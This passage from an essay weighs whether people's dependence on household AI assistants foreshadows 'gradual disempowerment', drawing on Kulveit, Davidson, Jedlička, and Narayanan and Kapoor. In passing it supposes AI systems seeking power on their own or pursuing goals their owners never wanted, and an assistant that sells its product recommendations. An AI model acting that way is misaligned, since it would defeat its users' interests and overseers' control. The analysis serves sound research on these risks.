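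That is probably the closest anyone has come to observing trust spread in the same people, but the chatbots changed too. In data from another 1,015 people, those who had talked to biased or overly agreeable chatbots asked for verdicts more often, so the product may encourage such requests. The histories also don't show whether people followed the advice, or whether asking for recipes led them to ask about their marriages.

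The volunteers underestimated how often they asked the chatbot for verdicts. When Cheng and colleagues showed them the analysis, many were surprised and unhappy, and some resolved to ask less often. The analysis showed how often they asked, which is easier to count than how well they would manage without the chatbot.

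## Does household dependence foreshadow gradual disempowerment?

Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether they should quit their job gives up some control over their own life, whereas gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about whole societies. It could come true even if everyone's judgement stayed as good as ever. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued for it in the machine learning conference paper *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their scenario requires neither a sudden jump in what AI can do nor an attempt by AI systems to seize power.

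### From cheaper labour to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. These systems do so partly because people make explicit choices, such as voting governments out or no longer buying from bad shops, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought. A factory stops if its workers walk out, and a government can't enforce a law that its own police refuse to enforce. Kulveit and colleagues think people tend to overlook this need because no society has ever been without it.

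AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so firms may automate even if their owners would rather not. The workers lose their wages and the power to withhold their work. A state that can tax AI companies instead of wages has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about oil-rich states that need little tax from their people. AI also helps organisations pursue what is already profitable, even when it is bad for people, such as making games that children find even harder to put down.

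Losses in one system then spread to the others. People without wages depend on the state for an income, just when the state needs them less. Richer companies can pay for more lobbying and more of the entertainment that affects what people vote for and buy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could reach a point where people can't get their influence back, so they call it an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Elections could still take place, but they would decide very little.

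Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model's long run, wages settle at the cost of the computing that would do the same job, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. This can happen without pay cuts. Suppose an economy produces £100 billion a year and pays £60 billion of it in wages. If output grows to £10 trillion and wages double to £120 billion, workers are twice as rich but their share has fallen from 60% to 1.2%. This is relative disempowerment, because people are better off but have much less say over what the economy does. It becomes absolute if they can no longer get what they need, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and electricity.

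Some of the loss could come early, through what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". People, schools and employers expect AI to take over, so they stop investing in human skills, possibly well before AI can replace those skills. A hospital that expects software to read all its scans in ten years might train fewer radiologists now. If the software turns out to be worse than expected, the hospital may have to use it anyway.

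### How much of this applies to a household

| Mechanism | Household counterpart | Match or mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| People steer companies by what they buy | An assistant picks the product or the repairer | Match |
| People steer governments by voting | None, unless the assistant also influences how people vote | Mismatch |
| Employers need human labour | Suppliers need the household's money, not its work | Mismatch |
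| States need taxpayers | None | Mismatch |
| Competition forces firms to automate | A family that cooks for itself doesn't go out of business | Mostly a mismatch |
| Anticipatory disinvestment | Parents don't teach budgeting, or builders leave out keyholes and wall controls | Partial match |
| Losses spread between systems | One company runs the speaker, the shop and the doorbell | Partial match |
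| People lose the means of restoring their influence | The old boiler timer is gone, or an upgrade can't be undone | Match for one home, but not for a society |

Household dependence doesn't match the most important parts of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The company that sells a smart speaker never needed its customers' labour, so automating their lights doesn't make them any less useful to it. It wants their money, and has a reason to please them as long as they have some. Gradual disempowerment could take that money away, but it would do so by replacing people at work. A robot vacuum may occasionally reduce a cleaner's hours, or a sensor may replace a carer's visit, but most of what people delegate at home is work that nobody was paid to do.

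Something like the labour mechanism may operate inside the family. A person who cooks every night has some say over what the others eat, partly because they could stop. If an agent plans and orders the meals, more of that say goes to whoever manages the agent. This could matter a good deal in an unhappy family, though it hardly matters in a happy one, where people listen to each other for other reasons.

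Competition is also mostly absent from household tasks such as laundry. Sharma and colleagues, who studied chatbot conversations, suggest that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the humans in those teams have given up their own values and judgements, and the teams still win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from what people want. But households do compete for things that are scarce. If a swimming class has 20 places and 60 families want one, a few parents with agents that book within a second of registration opening could force the rest to get agents too.

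### When one assistant shops for many homes

Consumer choice is the closest match, because a choice that hardly matters to one household can affect a manufacturer when half a million households make it the same way.

Suppose a million households buy a kettle this year, and one manufacturer is thinking of making its kettle last longer. If people choose for themselves, 10% of them notice the improvement and switch to that kettle. Others let one company's assistant choose, and it picks the same kettle for everyone who uses it. The result depends on how it picks:

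| Households using the assistant | Extra sales from the better kettle if the assistant picks the most durable | Extra sales from the better kettle if the assistant picks the highest bidder | Sales a manufacturer could get by bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 280,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| 50% | 550,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 80% | 820,000 | 20,000 | 800,000 |

When half of households use an assistant that looks for durability, building a better kettle becomes five and a half times as rewarding for manufacturers, but it becomes half as rewarding if the assistant sells its recommendation. Most people don't research kettles, so delegation could give consumers more power over manufacturers than they have now. It could also lead manufacturers to compete to please the company that owns the assistant. Real assistants presumably fall somewhere in between.

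No single household would have much reason to object. If a £20 kettle lasts four years instead of five, it costs £1 a year more, and nobody would spend an evening investigating that. Together, the households that use the assistant would lose £500,000 a year. If the manufacturer earned £3 on each kettle, it would pay up to £1.5 million for the half million sales.

A consumer group could investigate on everyone's behalf, though, by asking the assistant for a few hundred products and checking its choices. Because the households share an assistant, one test can uncover mistakes that affect half a million of them, which would be impossible if each household chose badly in its own way. This makes the kettle problem look fairly solvable, provided the assistant treats the testers like other customers.

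How much influence households could lose also depends on how much they have now. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the whole argument relies on an estimate of how well today's systems serve people, and that this estimate may be wrong. For example, the British energy customers who stayed on expensive default tariffs put little pressure on prices even before anyone had an AI agent, so an agent that switched suppliers for them would be unlikely to reduce that pressure.

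### Whether people would still be in charge

In the kettle example, households lose influence to a company that people own and run. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the hypothesis mostly comes down to two more familiar dangers: AI systems pursuing goals their owners never wanted, or a few people using AI to gain power over everyone else. If AI does what people want, he thinks, they can have it invest for them, and their wealth will protect their cultural and political influence. A government could give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns.

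Kulveit replied in the comments that investments are only as safe as the state that protects them. Another reply argued that a worker who loses their savings can go on earning, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Kulveit also objected that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, although culture largely creates them. He pointed out that anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money can influence the opinions of the very rich. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, having more money than the AI may not protect them.

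His example of influence slipping away is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a say in the taxes and could spend the money, whereas the present king gives the agency little more than his name. A commenter objected that English kings had hardly lost power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

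Families can quietly lose control of an AI assistant while formally remaining in charge of it, as Kulveit describes. The speaker may be in the mother's name and the subscription on the father's card, though neither of them chose the current assistant or knows what its routines do. They still have more control than a constitutional monarch has over income tax, because they can cancel the card.

Another co-author argued in the same comments that people might knowingly hand power to AI they can't rely on, because if trustworthy AI is slower or less capable, competitors who use the less trustworthy kind will win. Davidson accepted that competition would shift culture towards handing over more power, but he still worried more about AI that seeks power on its own. He also expected people to see the problem developing and respond to it.

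### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, develops that last point into a general criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He complains that the feedback in gradual scenarios only makes things worse, with each loss leading to another while people look on. Historically, people have often fought back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, the American screenwriters' union went on strike and demanded limits on AI. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only in passing and assume AI-assisted security forces would contain it.

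He also doubts the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, the United States and China have different institutions. People might change the course of AI before the most powerful systems arrive, just because they expect them. He calls this a "social singularity".

Jedlička is right that a scenario without resistance is incomplete, but strikes work because employers need the strikers. Screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because studios needed them to make programmes. If AI could write the programmes just as well, studios could keep working through a strike and save the writers' pay. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose this leverage, so examples from centuries when people had it are weak evidence that resistance would succeed without it. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and accepts that events could follow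 the gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest broke out.

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo describes how resistance could fade. Institutions start to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to challenge those decisions, and eventually the loss becomes irreversible. The studies of skill covered earlier support only part of this account. People may get worse at a task they hand over, but they may still be able to object to the result.

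As long as households have an income, they have leverage even if nobody needs their labour, because they can threaten to stop paying as customers. It is unclear whether they will use it. Jedlička draws on the psychological theory of reactance, which predicts that people will try to regain a valued freedom when they feel it is under threat. He adds that some people will instead become attached to the AI.

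In most of the cases of abandonment described earlier, people gave up devices they had little use for, which doesn't look like reactance. Giving up a device still prevents dependence on it, so Jedlička could fairly count this as feedback that slows the process. But it doesn't show that people would resist something they found useful.

Complaints about compulsory upgrades to Alexa+ are a better candidate for an early sign of disempowerment, but people may have complained because they found the new assistant worse, not because they had no choice. Amazon could test this by upgrading a large group on the same day and telling only a random half beforehand that they could go back. If the people who weren't told rated the assistant lower that evening, resentment at having no choice would be the likely reason.

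It is harder to say whether such resistance lasts once leaving is expensive. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that easy exits can weaken protest, because the customers who care most about quality leave first. By that reasoning, locked-in households should complain more, but their complaints may achieve less. Suppose a supplier adds a charge of £3 a month, or £180 over five years. In the earlier example, a household whose devices all work with other suppliers could leave for £90 and probably would. A household whose devices don't would have to spend £490 to leave, so it would complain but still pay the charge.

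Suppliers do sometimes give way. Wink postponed its subscription after complaints, and Eight Sleep gave its beds a Bluetooth backup after the Amazon outage. In both cases customers suddenly lost something, or were about to, and knew whom to blame. A household that hands over one small decision at a time never experiences a sudden loss like this. Setting the porch light to turn on at sunset doesn't feel like a threat to freedom, and the fortieth such rule feels no more threatening than the first. Reactance therefore seems likely to protect people from an abrupt takeover of their homes, but much less likely to protect them from dependence they build up themselves.

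### Whether AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the hypothesis more fundamentally. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because they first had to redesign their factories. AI brings benefits and harms only when people deploy it, so organisations and governments get many chances to intervene.

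They expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of telling AI what to do and checking that it does. Companies will always be tempted to let AI handle bigger tasks from start to finish, but doing so makes mistakes harder to see and control harder to keep. They argue that these risks will act as "a natural check against ceding too much control", because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business.

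Household adoption of smart thermostats has been about as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Amazon put Alexa+ on millions of speakers much faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having a product from using it. A family whose speaker can now book a plumber may still use it only as a kitchen timer.

Market forces look like a weaker check on AI at home, judging by Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of self-driving cars with social media. After a crash, everyone knows which company's car was involved, and careless companies have lost business. It is much harder to prove that a social media feed harmed someone, so neither the market nor regulators have done much about it. A heating agent that leaves the house at 12°C fails as obviously as a car that crashes, but the harm from an assistant that picks a slightly worse kettle is hard to prove, as it is with a feed. By Narayanan and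 Kapoor's reasoning, market forces shouldn't be expected to correct that assistant.

They prefer audits, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and giving software only the access it needs, rather than asking people to approve every action. They say that people either end up approving requests without checking them, or the product that asks for approval loses out to a less careful one that doesn't. For a household agent, the measures they prefer could mean a weekly spending limit, a day to cancel any order, and no way for the software that buys groceries to unlock the front door.

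Narayanan and Kapoor consider an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device. Its misbehaviour could be catastrophic, but they think the bigger problem would be that one company had so much power. They list concentration of power among risks that are "extremely serious" but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They and Kulveit could therefore agree about how automating small household tasks affects people but disagree about what it eventually leads to.

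In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit replies to economists who assume that advanced AI will leave the basic structure of the economy unchanged. He grants that this assumption mostly worked for earlier technologies, but thinks it will fail for AI that can do what people do. The same reply applies to the comparison with electricity, because factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors still needed workers, who could strike.

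AI has become far more capable since *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) doesn't treat that as evidence against the original argument. It says the argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. The speed at which organisations give up control is therefore a better test of the argument than any new model. The guide also leaves open what happens after the period it describes. Kulveit and colleagues are most worried about a time when AI can do nearly all human work, so both accounts could be right about different decades.

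### Cause, early sign, small-scale model or analogy

For shopping and for checking an agent's work, the household is a small-scale model of gradual disempowerment. People stop looking closely because the results are usually fine, and they lose influence to the company behind the product without noticing. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes the same process mathematically for a single user, whose adviser gains control at the rate that the user stops questioning it. If the household is a good model, what works at home should work elsewhere. For example, if a yearly review of all their automations made families more likely to correct an agent's bad choices, a similar review should help officials who use AI to decide benefit claims. If it made no difference to the officials, the resemblance would be superficial.

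Depending on AI at home is only an analogy for losing the influence that comes from paid work and taxation. A family with forty automations is as valuable to its employers and government as it was before. If that is right, household delegation and people's wider influence should be able to change independently. Most homes in a country could use AI agents while wages and elections mattered as much as ever, or most people could lose their jobs to AI while still doing small household tasks themselves.

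Household dependence is probably a poor early sign of gradual disempowerment, because homes are likely to change later than firms. Unlike most families, firms have competitors, which may be why programmers were letting agents run without approval while most homes still had an ordinary thermostat. Household delegation would be a useful warning if regions with more of it later saw larger falls in wages' share of income or in political participation, even after researchers accounted for local employers' use of AI.

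It could still be a minor cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, but Jedlička suggests one way it might contribute. He expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a political bloc that defends it. People who depend on AI to run their homes could join them. If a government proposed to switch off a dangerous system for a month, and that system also read post to blind people and unlocked families' front doors, many voters would have a good reason to object. Researchers could test this by giving AI assistants to a random half of several thousand households and asking everyone a year later whether they would support such a shutdown. If the households with assistants were clearly less willing, their dependence would have made it harder for society to change course.
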